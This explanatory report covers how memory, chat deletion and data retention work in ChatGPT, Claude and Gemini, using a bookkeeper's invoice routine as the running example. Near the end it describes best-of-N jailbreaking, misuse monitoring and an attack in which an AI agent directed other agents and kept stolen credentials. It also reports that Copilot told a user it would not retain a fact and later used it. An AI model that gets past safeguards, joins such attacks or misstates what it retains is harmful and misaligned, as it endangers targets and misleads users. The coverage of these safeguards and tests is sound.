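Pausing Claude's memory does not turn off chat search, which has its own setting. On a paid plan, the bookkeeper could pause memory and still ask Claude to find September's method. If the bookkeeper turns off search but leaves memory on, Claude can read the topic file but cannot look up the conversation behind it. TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* (2026) advises users to check both settings if they want to limit what Claude can access of their history.

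According to the same article, users cannot switch memory off for Cowork while keeping it on in chat. A bookkeeper who wants Cowork to prepare a ledger without the stored routine would have to pause memory everywhere or run Cowork on their own computer, where Cowork does not use memory. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was separate from this shared memory in late August.

Gemini has two main switches. Memory determines whether it uses past chats for personalization, and Keep Activity determines whether new chats go into the user's saved activity. Gemini generates its insights from saved activity, so if the user switches off only Memory, new chats still accumulate there and Gemini could use them later. Google does not specify whether Gemini skips those chats when the user switches Memory back on. With Keep Activity off, new chats stay out of saved activity, so Gemini should have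 no record of them to draw on.

In July, switching off Keep Activity cut Gemini off from Gmail, Google Drive, Google Calendar and most other connected apps, according to Google's help page on Gemini activity. In October, it also disabled the remote browser and remote computer that Gemini uses for longer tasks. The bookkeeper could still paste in a bank statement but not ask Gemini to find the matching invoices in Gmail. Gemini regains access to the connected apps when the user switches Keep Activity back on.

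Neither switch deletes a user's saved instructions, so an invoice routine written there remains. The bookkeeper could also put the routine in a Gem. With Keep Activity off, Google still saves the Gem but not the chats held with it, so the bookkeeper would have to edit the Gem to keep improvements from one month's chat.

ChatGPT users can also select "Don't mention this again" for individual details, which makes ChatGPT less likely to refer to a detail but doesn't delete the chat or file it came from. In some cases, they can also mark a source as not relevant. These options may help when an outdated invoice step keeps coming up, although OpenAI doesn't promise that ChatGPT will stop mentioning it.

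### Projects, locked chats and separate accounts

A ChatGPT project groups related chats, files and instructions. With default memory, chats on most plans can draw on conversations inside and outside the project. On Enterprise and Edu plans, they can draw only on other conversations in the same project, though they can still use the user's saved memories.

Project-only memory excludes those saved memories too, and stops chats outside the project from referring to conversations inside it. Within the project, ChatGPT can still use earlier chats. If the bookkeeper does every month's matching in one project, the routine can keep improving there, but ChatGPT can't use it when they ask about the same invoices in an ordinary chat.

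This separation could make the routine more reliable for a bookkeeper with several clients, whose similar entries might otherwise displace each other. A separate project for each client would keep one firm's rules for credit notes out of another firm's ledger.

OpenAI has let users change an existing project's memory setting since August 14. When they choose project-only memory, ChatGPT removes that project's information from the memory it uses elsewhere, which can take a few hours. The project keeps its chats and files. Users have to choose this setting for each project, and it works only if memory is on for the account. ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer tasks, is unavailable in projects that use project-only memory.

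OpenAI does not provide a list of what ChatGPT remembers within a project. To stop ChatGPT from using a particular conversation, the bookkeeper has to delete the chat or, where the settings permit, move it to another project. They can also save ChatGPT's best version of the routine as a project source, which makes it visible and lets later chats in the project use it.

Shared projects always use project-only memory. This keeps each member's personal memories out, but ChatGPT can draw on all of the project's chats, files and instructions. A new colleague could use the bookkeeper's routine on their first day without having corrected any matches. Business, Enterprise and Edu projects can have up to 100 collaborators, so material kept separate from the rest of the bookkeeper's account can still be available to many other people. The project cannot return to default memory, even if the owner removes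 everyone else.

Claude automatically separates memory and chat search by project. If a bookkeeper described an invoice routine in a project, it would not be available in ordinary chats, and vice versa. To use the routine in both places, the bookkeeper would have to copy it across.

OpenAI began releasing locked chats on October 20. Locked chats require a four-digit PIN or the device's authentication, and they do not appear in the regular history or search. They can use ordinary memory, but new messages in them do not personalize regular chats. Before the launch, Android Authority found a description of the feature in a new build of the app and suggested it would suit people who share their devices.

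Locking an old chat does not remove what ChatGPT has already remembered from it. If the bookkeeper locks all four invoice chats after ChatGPT has stored the routine, ChatGPT can still follow the routine in other chats. A step added to a locked chat stays in that chat, where the bookkeeper can return to it each month. If the bookkeeper permanently unlocks the chat, ChatGPT may use the whole conversation for regular memory.

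A second account separates material more completely. At the end of October, OpenAI began letting users of its mobile apps switch between two accounts, each with its own chats, memory and settings. A bookkeeper with one account for work and another for home would find the invoice routine only in the work account.

### Administrators' settings

In a company workspace, ChatGPT administrators can manage memory settings and assign permissions by role. If they disable memory for the workspace, it is also off in every project. Selecting Personalized for a temporary chat does not override the workspace's restrictions. The employer's compliance records still include locked chats, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*. Parents or guardians can manage some memory settings on a linked teenager's account.

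On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, owners control sensitive topics separately from memory in general. Even if an owner allows these topics, Claude saves nothing about them until the member opts in. Owners cannot read or edit members' memories. The log records changes to the organization's memory setting but not members' own edits, so a firm could not use it to find out who added a bad step to an invoice file.

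An owner cannot pause memory for the whole organization the way a member can pause their own. When an owner turns memory off, Anthropic immediately and permanently deletes every member's memories. If a firm turned memory off for a week-long security review, the bookkeeper's topic file would be gone when the firm turned it back on. Anthropic says the deletion covers memory data, not chats, so the bookkeeper might still recover the steps from an old conversation.

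Google Workspace administrators control Gemini's activity settings for work and school accounts. Google also sells Gemini Enterprise, a separate product that can build a memory from an employee's work patterns and connected apps such as Microsoft Outlook, according to Google Cloud's *Configure personalization and memory* (March 2026 or earlier).

### Safety context when memory is off

In rare, high-risk cases, ChatGPT can use limited context from earlier conversations even when Memory is off or the user is in an Unpersonalized temporary chat. According to OpenAI's May 2026 blog post *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, a model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier signs of danger. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

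OpenAI trained ChatGPT itself to use this context, so the notes can affect its answers. For example, a user might threaten a colleague in one chat and ask in another how to find out someone's daily route home. The second question could seem harmless by itself, but with a note about the threat, ChatGPT can refuse to help or try to calm the user down.

OpenAI reported that, in tests spanning several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, safe responses improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. It chose difficult cases for these tests and did not publish the success rates, so the figures do not show how often ChatGPT still responded unsafely. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate summary could make ChatGPT unnecessarily cautious with a user. In ordinary chats,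 however, users showed no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries.

OpenAI says the summaries are not meant for personalization or long-term memory. It would have no reason to include the bookkeeper's invoice steps in them, so this exception should not bring the routine back after the bookkeeper switches Memory off. OpenAI does not specify how long it keeps the summaries or whether it can create one from a temporary chat.

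In May, the system covered only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, though OpenAI said it might explore similar methods for biology and cyber safety. It probably would not have covered someone who used separate chats to work out parts of a cyberattack. If OpenAI extended the summaries to such cases, a user who switched Memory off would lose the stored steps of the attack, but ChatGPT could still connect the warning signs across chats.

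## What deleting a memory or a chat removes

Turning memory off or pausing it leaves stored material in place. The user has to delete that material, and an assistant may hold the same information in several places. By the fourth month, for example, ChatGPT could have the bookkeeper's step for grouping direct debits in the original chat, a saved memory, its synthesized memory, a finished ledger among the user's files, and a later reply that applied the step again. Deleting one copy does not necessarily delete the others.

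Ding and colleagues use the term deletion propagation for the property a user might expect here: when someone deletes a record, the system also deletes whatever it derived from that record. They point out that nothing in an assistant built on a language model guarantees this, so a deleted record can survive in a summary. In 2026, the main deletion controls differed a good deal in how far they reached:

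| Action | What it removes | What it leaves | Date of description (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: delete a chat | The chat and any connected-app data kept in it | Saved memories made from it | Late October |
| ChatGPT: archive a chat | Nothing | The chat and its connected-app data | Fall |
| ChatGPT: delete a saved memory | That entry | Mentions in past chats | Late October |
| ChatGPT: "Don't mention this again" | Nothing | The source of the detail | Late October |
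| ChatGPT: "Delete and turn off memory" | What the memory summary shows | Past chats | Late October |
| Claude, older design: delete a chat | The chat and its contribution to the summary | The same details from other chats | Late August |
| Claude, topic files: delete a chat | The chat | Topic files made from it | Late August |
| Claude: delete a topic file | That file | The chats behind it | Late August |
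| Claude: reset | All memories, including those in projects | Past chats | Late August |
| Gemini: delete a chat | The chat and its use in personalization | Saved instructions, data in connected apps | Late October |
| Gemini: disconnect an app | Gemini's access to the app | Details already in past chats | Late October |

### Copies in other messages

The assistant's replies can also contain the information a user wants forgotten, and they are easy to overlook. *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026) describes a user who owns three bikes, buys a fourth, and later asks the assistant to forget the purchase but keep the rest of the conversation. The researchers remove both the user's message and the assistant's reply, because the reply had congratulated the user and repeated the new total.

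Later replies can also reveal deleted information indirectly. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, describes a user who tells a chatbot that they live in Paris. If the user deletes that message and the reply confirming it, a reader can still work out the city from later replies. Ohrimenko found that the user's location remained in the same way in Gemini, which lets users delete single prompts. ChatGPT users can only delete the whole conversation, which removes the replies too.

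Ohrimenko proposes a strict definition of deletion. A reply depends on a message if the message was in the context window when the model wrote the reply. It also depends on the message if the window contained an earlier reply that did. To delete the message, the system must delete every reply that depends on it. Nobody has to judge whether a particular reply reveals the information, but the system may delete a lot of harmless material. If an app inserts the invoice step into a conversation about dinner, the replies about dinner must be deleted too. Ohrimenko's prototype, DeLLM, reduces this loss by giving the model only the most relevant past messages and recording which ones it used for each reply.

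Some facts survive even this kind of deletion because the user left clues to them in unrelated messages. For *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 456 secrets into long simulated conversations and marked every combination of messages that implied each one. In one kind of case, a contract names a firm, a filing names the firm's owner, and dinner records name the owner's spouse. Together, these records connect the firm to the spouse. Deletion succeeds only if it removes every message that states the secret and at least one message from each combination that implies it.

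Deleting the messages that stated a secret, plus an average of three others, was enough to prevent it from being inferred, and no secret required deleting more than five others. Those other messages are hard to find because fewer than 2% of the clues were in the same session as the original statement. When Zhang and colleagues deleted only the statement, their test assistants found the secret less often, but the same models could still work out 85% to 99% of the secrets when given the surviving clues directly.

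A capable model could similarly infer parts of the bookkeeper's routine. For example, it could infer the grouping rule from a ledger that shows four invoices beside one bank payment, even though the rule isn't written there. Zhang and colleagues tested facts rather than procedures, so it is unclear how often a model would recover a whole routine this way.

### Separate copies in ChatGPT

According to OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT*, a help page from fall 2026, a deleted conversation disappears from the user's history immediately and OpenAI's support staff cannot restore it. OpenAI takes longer to delete its own copies. Deleting a conversation also removes any data from connected apps that ChatGPT kept in it, such as the text of a supplier's email. "Delete all chats" includes conversations in projects. Archiving only hides a chat from the main list.

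ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats, so deleting one does not delete the other. Turning saved memories off does not delete existing memories, according to OpenAI. To remove a saved detail completely, users have to delete both the memory and the chat where they first shared it, then check for it in the memory summary, other regular and archived chats, Library files and connected apps. Disconnecting Gmail stops ChatGPT from reading more email but does not delete chats that already used emails.

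The effect of deletion on synthesized memory is less clear. OpenAI tells users to remove unwanted details from both the summary and the chats, but does not say whether deleting a chat also removes the memories created from it through dreaming. Because the summary page is incomplete, the bookkeeper may find no invoice item there to delete. In that case, they can only delete the sources and give the memory time to update.

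"Don't mention this again" and telling ChatGPT not to use a detail in future answers both suppress the detail instead of deleting it. This is useful for a painful subject, such as the person in OpenAI's example instruction, "don't bring up Stan again", though ChatGPT presumably has to keep some record of Stan to follow it. Suppression is a poor way to remove a routine, because ChatGPT could still group a user's direct debits correctly without mentioning where it learned to do so.

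*Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* compares suppression with a system that prevents the model from reading selected parts of its memory. In the configuration the researchers chose, the model disclosed fewer deleted answers with this system than when a prompt only told it to forget. An instruction leaves the information readable and relies on the model to ignore it.

### Claude's change in 2026

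Before the switch to topic files, Claude updated its memory summary within 24 hours to leave out any chat that a user had deleted or that had expired under an organization's retention settings. If the bookkeeper had explained the direct-debit step in only one chat, deleting that chat would have removed the step from memory by the next day.

With topic files, Claude keeps the related memory entries when a conversation expires or the user deletes it. To remove the entries, the user has to delete each one from the list of topics or tell Claude to forget it. Anthropic's help page from late August states twice that deleting a conversation does not remove its memory entries, but it is a little confusing because it also describes memory as reflecting changes to conversations "as they happen".

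The new design makes it easier to delete chats without losing useful memories. The bookkeeper can delete a conversation full of a client's bank details and keep the general steps for matching invoices. They can also delete a faulty memory file about invoices and keep the old chats as a record of their work. In the older design, the summary depended on the chats, so deleting chats also reduced what Claude remembered.

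The disadvantage is that deleting a chat no longer removes as much as many people would expect. Someone who confides in Claude, regrets it and deletes the conversation may not realize that a topic file still contains the main points. To remove those, they have to open the memory settings and work out which files to delete. Anthropic does not describe any way to list all the entries that came from one chat.

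The older design was therefore safer for withdrawing a single conversation but less convenient for removing information that came up repeatedly. If the bookkeeper had discussed the routine in all four invoice chats, they would have had to delete all four to remove it through the chat history. With topic files, deleting one file may remove the whole routine from memory, though chat search on a paid plan can still find the conversations.

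In late August, Anthropic still offered the older design on Enterprise plans, so deleting the same kind of chat could have different results depending on which version a person's employer used.

### Chats and connected apps in Gemini

Google links chat deletion to memory more directly. In late October 2026, it told users to delete a past chat if they wanted Gemini to stop using information from that chat for personalization. Eligible users can also delete individual details from the memory summary. Users must delete saved instructions separately.

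Deleting a Gemini chat also deletes any documents and apps created in it with Canvas, Gemini's workspace for writing and coding, according to Google's undated help page *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*. If the bookkeeper had Gemini write up the routine in a Canvas document, they would need to copy it elsewhere before deleting the chat to keep it. People with work or school accounts cannot delete their Gemini chats because an administrator controls the activity records.

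To remove information that Gemini got from a connected app, users have to delete every chat that contains it and disconnect the app, according to Google. For example, Gemini might have found a supplier's payment schedule in an email. It may still find the schedule in a past chat if the user only disconnects Gmail, or in the email if they only delete the chats.

The bookkeeper could instead delete the email and leave Gmail connected, but Gemini's answers may not change for several days. If Gemini still answers correctly the next morning, the deletion hasn't necessarily failed.

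### Resets and deletion by an organization's owner

Resetting memory in Claude permanently deletes all of the user's memories, including those in projects. If the user turns memory on again, Claude starts without them. The bookkeeper would lose the vegetarian preference and the notes on every other client along with the invoice routine. A reset does not delete old chats.

ChatGPT's closest equivalent is "Delete and turn off memory", which removes the information shown in the memory summary and turns Memory off. OpenAI does not specify whether this also removes details that the summary leaves out. ChatGPT can rebuild memories from past chats if Memory is turned back on, so a user who wants a lasting reset also has to delete those chats.

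Gemini was harder to reset. For *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) audited free accounts on five AI assistants in June and July 2026. Google's instructions described an option to delete all memories, but it was unavailable in the Gemini accounts they used, so they deleted the complete activity history instead.

In Claude, an organization's owner can also delete every member's memories by turning memory off for the organization. Members then lose access to the memory setting.

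The organization's data exports include members' memories, so an owner could make a copy before turning memory off. Members can also export their own memories beforehand and later try Claude's experimental import feature. These copies are useful if the deletion is a mistake. If the organization is trying to remove a harmful procedure, it also has to deal with the exports, because someone could use them to import the procedure again.

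The owner cannot delete a single error from everyone's memory and leave the rest. If several bookkeepers have saved the same wrong rule for credit notes, the owner has to either ask each of them to correct it or delete everything the group has stored.

### How deleted memories return

A deleted memory can come back if its source still exists, which is called regeneration. If the bookkeeper deletes the invoice item from ChatGPT's memory summary but keeps the four chats, dreaming could recreate the item from them. OpenAI does not say whether ChatGPT tracks deleted items to avoid this.

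Deleted memories were less likely to come back with ChatGPT's first memory feature. It had no background process, so a deleted entry would normally return only if the subject came up again. Claude's topic files have a similar advantage, but on a paid plan, a search could bring the old invoice steps into a new conversation, and Claude could then save them in a new file.

An assistant can also repeat deleted information without saving it as a memory again. Ohrimenko removed a fact from the saved memories of Microsoft's Copilot and asked Copilot to forget it. Copilot replied that it would not retain the fact, but later referred to it because the fact was still in the chat history. ChatGPT also repeated a fact that the user had asked it to forget. This is unsurprising within one conversation, since the message containing the fact is still in the context window.

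These were individual demonstrations, so they do not show how often the problem occurs. Deleting all the visible sources may not always be enough, since Jarin and colleagues found some leakage from all five assistants even after clearing both chats and memories.

A deleted memory might also return when a user restores an earlier version of the saved-memory list. Where ChatGPT keeps these versions, OpenAI does not specify whether deleting an entry also removes it from them. A bookkeeper who restores an old list to recover one useful memory could bring back the deleted invoice routine as well.

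### Removing the invoice routine from ChatGPT

To remove the routine, the bookkeeper should delete the sources first and the memories afterwards. In the opposite order, ChatGPT could recreate a memory while the bookkeeper is still looking for old chats. The following procedure uses the controls that OpenAI described in late October 2026:

1. Copy anything worth keeping, such as a finished ledger, to a place outside ChatGPT that it cannot access.
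2. Open a Personalized temporary chat and ask what ChatGPT remembers about matching the firm's invoices. A regular chat would add another copy of the routine to the history.
3. Delete the four invoice chats and any later chats that repeat or apply the steps. Check archived chats, locked chats and projects too. **Skipping this step can bring the routine back**, because ChatGPT can create a new memory from any of these chats that remain.
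4. Delete Library files that contain the steps or would allow ChatGPT to work them out, including ledgers from previous months.
5. Remove emails or documents that describe the routine from connected apps, or disconnect those apps.
6. Remove the steps from custom instructions and project sources. Any skill or script saved for the task needs separate deletion.
7. Delete the invoice items from the memory summary and saved memories, where the account has them. "Don't mention this again" is not a substitute.
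8. Wait for the changes to take effect, then give ChatGPT a new bank statement in another Personalized temporary chat. OpenAI does not give a fixed time for memory updates, but Jarin and colleagues waited 48 hours before testing.

The statement in the last step should include a direct debit that covers several invoices. If ChatGPT matches it correctly without help, a copy of the routine may remain, but ChatGPT may also have worked out the answer by itself. The bookkeeper can give the same statement to an Unpersonalized temporary chat for comparison. If ChatGPT repeatedly groups the invoices in the Personalized chat but not in the Unpersonalized one, the bookkeeper should look again for a surviving memory, instruction or connected source.

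## How long providers keep copies

After a user deletes a chat, the provider may keep a copy for weeks or years. The assistant never reads these copies, so erasing them affects only the user's privacy and the provider's ability to investigate misuse. When a chat still in the user's history expires, the assistant also loses access to it.

Suppose the bookkeeper deletes the four invoice chats from ChatGPT on March 1. ChatGPT can't search them on March 2, though OpenAI may keep the text until the end of the month. ChatGPT's answers don't change when OpenAI erases the text, because ChatGPT had already lost access to it. If the bookkeeper instead keeps the chats but works for a firm that deletes every chat after 90 days, ChatGPT loses each one at that point, along with any step of the routine it hadn't stored elsewhere.

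### Retention windows in late 2026

OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a help page from November 2026, gives 30 days as the normal limit for deleted and temporary chats. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, an undated page on Claude's personal plans, gives the same limit for deleted chats. Google has a shorter limit for Gemini's temporary chats and a much longer one for chats that human reviewers have seen.

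| Material | How long the provider keeps it | Kind of store | Date of description (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: saved and archived chats | Until the user or a workspace policy deletes them | Live store | November |
| ChatGPT: deleted chats | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Retained copy | November |
| ChatGPT: temporary chats | Up to 30 days | Retained copy | November |
| ChatGPT: logs of deleted saved memories | Up to 30 days | Retained copy | Late October |
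| ChatGPT Enterprise: saved chats | No limit by default; owners can set 90 days or more | Live store | May |
| OpenAI API with zero retention | Not kept after processing, with one exception | None | August |
| Claude: deleted chats | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Retained copy | Undated |
| Claude: incognito chats | 30 days, or longer under an organization's policy | Retained copy | Late November |
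| Claude: chats used in training | Up to 5 years, de-identified | Retained copy | Undated |
| Claude: flagged chats | Up to 2 years; safety scores up to 7 years | Retained copy | Undated |
| Claude: data sent with feedback | 5 years | Retained copy | Undated |
| Claude Enterprise: saved chats | No limit by default; owners can set 30 days or more | Live store | November |
| Claude API: prompts and responses | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Retained copy | Undated |
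| Gemini: saved activity | 18 months by default; 3 months, 36 months or no limit by choice | Live store | Late October |
| Gemini: temporary chats, and chats with Keep Activity off | 72 hours | Live store for 24 hours, then retained copy | Late October |
| Gemini: chats seen by reviewers | Up to 3 years | Retained copy | Late October |
| Gemini: saved instructions | Until the user deletes them | Live store | Late October |

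Google keeps Gemini's temporary chats for 72 hours, partly in case of a system failure, but Gemini uses only the last 24 hours as context.

### Copies that outlast the normal limit

OpenAI may keep a deleted chat for more than 30 days to meet security or legal obligations. The 30-day limit also does not apply to chats that OpenAI had already de-identified and separated from the user's account. OpenAI gives no maximum retention period for any of these cases.

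If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as a violation of its usage policy, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the scores from its safety classifiers (programs that rate chats for signs of harm) for up to seven. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* lists the same periods for business customers.

Anthropic may keep de-identified copies of a user's chats for up to five years if the user lets it train on them. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training, but Anthropic does not specify whether deletion also erases the de-identified copy early.

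Google has people review some Gemini chats to judge answer quality and look for violations of its terms. It disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, and it keeps reviewed chats for up to three years even if the user deletes their activity. Gemini cannot use a disconnected copy to personalize that user's answers, but the text may still identify people. If a bookkeeper pasted in an invoice, a reviewer could read the names of the firm and its supplier. Google asks users not to enter confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see.

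Google does not send temporary chats, or chats held with Keep Activity off, to the reviewers who help improve its AI unless the user submits feedback. Reviewers may still see these chats for safety reasons.

Providers may keep chats much longer when a user sends feedback. With Google's Keep Activity setting off, a report about one wrong invoice match may include the last 24 hours of the user's chats. Google keeps reviewed feedback and the associated conversations for up to three years, so a chat that it would otherwise have kept for 72 hours could remain until 2029. Anthropic keeps data associated with a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a bug report for five years.

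### Whether memories expire with the chats

When chats expire automatically, an assistant can still follow a routine from them unless the memories made from those chats expire too. This rarely arises on personal ChatGPT accounts because OpenAI does not automatically delete saved chats. If a bookkeeper never deletes their first chat about invoices, ChatGPT may still be able to use it years later.

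A workspace policy can remove ChatGPT chats, but OpenAI does not state whether the synthesized memory still includes information from them afterward. Saved memories probably remain, as they do when users delete chats themselves.

Claude's topic files remain after chats expire or are deleted, whereas the older summary drops information from those chats. Anthropic also says that memory follows an organization's chat retention policy, which might mean that each topic file has its own expiry date. But Anthropic does not explain when a file's retention period would start, and it mentions only chats, projects and artifacts (documents and small apps that Claude creates) in its instructions for setting retention periods.

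Gemini is the only one of the three that deletes personal users' saved chats by default. Deleting a chat by hand stops Gemini from using it for personalization, so automatic deletion may do the same. Google does not state whether automatic deletion also removes insights already added to Gemini's memory summary.

If a bookkeeper wrote a routine in Gemini's saved instructions and set a three-month limit for activity, Google would delete the chats in which they worked it out but keep the routine.

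### Retention settings for businesses

ChatGPT Enterprise owners can set a retention period of at least 90 days for their workspace, according to OpenAI's *Data governance and compliance* (2025, last updated May 2026). OpenAI warns that a shorter period limits how many chats ChatGPT can refer to and may significantly affect the user's experience.

On ChatGPT's Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare plans, files in a user's Library follow the workspace's policy. In Enterprise workspaces, some files not saved to the Library can expire after 48 hours. After a Library file expires in ChatGPT, OpenAI's backups may hold it for up to another 30 days.

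ChatGPT Business owners can delete members' saved memories by turning memory off for the workspace, according to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)*. But if OpenAI deactivates a workspace because of a missed payment, it keeps the chats and memories and restores them when the owner pays. Memories could therefore survive a long gap in the subscription.

Claude Enterprise allows shorter retention periods than ChatGPT Enterprise, but ordinary use can extend them. Anthropic's *Configure custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans*, from November 2026, sets the minimum at 30 days from the last activity in a chat, and opening the chat counts as activity. If the bookkeeper sends a last message on March 1 and nobody opens the chat again, Anthropic deletes it after March 31, but if the bookkeeper opens it every few weeks to check the steps, the chat can last indefinitely. Anthropic does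 not specify whether the period restarts when Claude finds the chat through a search.

Chats in a Claude project follow the project's retention period, not the one set for chats. If a firm sets 30 days for chats but no period for projects, Anthropic keeps the project chats indefinitely. Opening the project, editing its files or sending a message in it restarts the period for everything inside. An invoice routine that several people use in a project is therefore unlikely to expire.

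When an owner shortens the retention period, Anthropic schedules everything older than the new limit for permanent deletion as soon as the owner saves the change. Deleting large amounts of data can take several days, but owners can't rely on that delay to undo a mistake.

Some material is outside these controls or has different limits. According to its *API and data retention*, Anthropic sets no default retention period for transcripts of Cowork sessions in the cloud, but it deletes a session that Claude started from a chat along with that chat. On Team and Enterprise plans, an owner can read members' incognito chats in the organization's data exports.

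### The New York Times preservation order

For several months in 2025, a court order prevented OpenAI from deleting most users' chats on its normal schedule. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, alleging that OpenAI's models reproduced its articles word for word. The plaintiffs argued that ChatGPT's logs, including those users had deleted, could contain evidence. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", VentureBeat reported.

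OpenAI complied immediately but did not tell users until June 5. For more than three weeks, people went on deleting chats and using temporary ones without knowing that OpenAI was keeping them.

*How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025) lists the customers affected by the order. It covered users of ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and most customers of the API, which developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. API customers with zero-retention contracts were unaffected because OpenAI had no copies of their data to preserve. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu were also exempt, even though OpenAI stored those customers' chats. At a hearing on May 27, the court clarified that the order excluded Enterprise.

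OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider the order and appealed to the district judge, arguing that the demand was far too broad and conflicted with its privacy commitments. At the May hearing, Wang indicated that the order was temporary and told the two sides to plan a sample to test whether deleted chats differed materially from the ones users had kept.

The duty to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025. In an October 22 update to Lightcap's post, OpenAI said it was still storing a limited set of user data from April to September because the newspaper continued to demand it. It no longer had to keep any conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. OpenAI said it would not hand the remaining data to the newspaper or the court at that time, and gave no date for deleting it. The set probably begins in April, before the order, because chats that users deleted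 late that month were still within their 30-day limit on May 13.

The order could override users' deletions because OpenAI's 30-day deletion promise has an exception for legal obligations. A user can remove a chat from their account, but only OpenAI can erase the remaining copy, and the court had told it not to. OpenAI had to keep these copies apart, so they did not return to ChatGPT's memory. It stored them in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open, and only to meet legal obligations.

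If the bookkeeper had deleted the four invoice chats in June 2025, ChatGPT could no longer have looked up the routine in them. But OpenAI might still have had the full text that October, so the deletion would not have protected the firm's privacy during those months.

### Zero retention and misuse monitoring

Some businesses have contracts under which the provider keeps no copies. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) sets out terms under which the company does not keep eligible API customers' prompts or the model's responses after processing a request, except for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which it keeps for manual review and reporting.

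Anthropic had offered similar contracts but restricted them on June 9, 2026, when it began requiring 30 days of retention for its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one gets past the model's safeguards. A system that checks each prompt separately and then discards it may miss the pattern.

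By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read these stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and a log they cannot alter records each access. The change did not affect Claude's personal plans, where Anthropic already kept chats.

Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that banks, healthcare providers and law firms found it difficult to use the new models on these terms, and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of them. On September 1, Anthropic offered a compromise in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026). Customers would store the monitoring data in cloud storage they controlled, and eligible customers could have zero retention until the system was ready. According to Anthropic's November help page *Covered Models*, the company may change or withdraw the interim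 zero-retention arrangement.

Anthropic's new system is now in public beta. Pogorelec (2026) reported on November 25, in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, that automated software looks for patterns across the stored conversations and sends the customer's security team alerts that omit the prompts and responses. Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can read the conversations. OpenAI has been testing a similar system that gives the company only the type and severity of any misuse it detects.

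Retained copies can help catch people who build up harmful material over many sessions, even though the assistant never reads those copies. Pogorelec cites an operation against roughly 50 organizations in which an AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Each request in such an operation might look harmless by itself.

This kind of accumulation is still possible under zero retention, because the customer's own software can save notes after each session and send them to the model with the next request. The bookkeeper's firm could use this method to build an assistant that improves its invoice routine every month, while the provider stores none of the notes.

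## Tests of whether deletion works

Users and outside researchers cannot see whether a commercial assistant has erased a deleted memory. They can only question the assistant afterwards. Researchers can learn more by building a memory system themselves, because they can then inspect its contents and compare it with a copy that never held the information.

### The FORGETMENOT audit

The FORGETMENOT audit by Jarin and colleagues covers ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika. The researchers considered four other assistants but left them out. Perplexity and Meta AI dropped their long-term memory features during the study, Mistral allowed only about 25 messages a day, and Grok's bot detection blocked the automated testing.

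The researchers invented two users, each with 83 personal attributes, including a favorite food, a passport number and a history of self-harm. They chose unusual values that an assistant would be unlikely to guess. A language model then wrote conversations in which these users revealed the details while asking for help with everyday tasks such as writing an email. In one version, the users only mentioned the details in passing. In the other, they pasted in text containing phrases such as "remember this" and then asked for a summary or a rewrite.

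In June and July 2026, a browser script typed the conversations into free accounts and questioned the assistants under three memory settings: with the chats and stored memories intact, with only the chats deleted, and with both deleted. The whole audit included about 3,800 sessions.

Jarin and colleagues checked each assistant's memory page, asked the assistant what it remembered about the user, and asked for each attribute by name. They also tried indirect prompts, such as a task that required the detail or an urgent request to complete the sentence "my date of birth is...". They repeated each experiment three times. To judge whether an answer revealed the right value, they used another model, GPT-4.1, whose judgments matched human labels on 99% of a sample of 500 answers.

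### What the memory page leaves out

Jarin and colleagues measured how much of an assistant's memory a user can see, using the accounts with chats deleted and stored memories kept. The table gives the share of the 83 attributes each method recovered when users had mentioned the details only in passing.

| Assistant | Memory page | General question | Question about each attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
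| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 31.3% | 71.1% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 42.2% | 48.2% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18.1% | 34.9% |
| Gemini | 0% | 16.9% | 30.1% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 6.0% | 25.3% |

On average, specific questions recovered 21 percentage points more of the attributes than the memory page showed, but the gap varied widely between assistants. ChatGPT's page showed 33 attributes, but ChatGPT revealed 59 when asked about each one separately. Gemini's and Copilot's pages showed none, so everything those assistants revealed counts toward the gap. Claude's page showed as many attributes as the questions recovered. In the accounts with pasted text, the average gap was 25.5 points.

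Lucky guesses may explain part of the gap. ChatGPT revealed 71% of the attributes at some point, but only 35% of its answers to the specific questions revealed one. If one correct answer among several is enough to count an attribute as stored, an assistant that guesses has several chances to be right.

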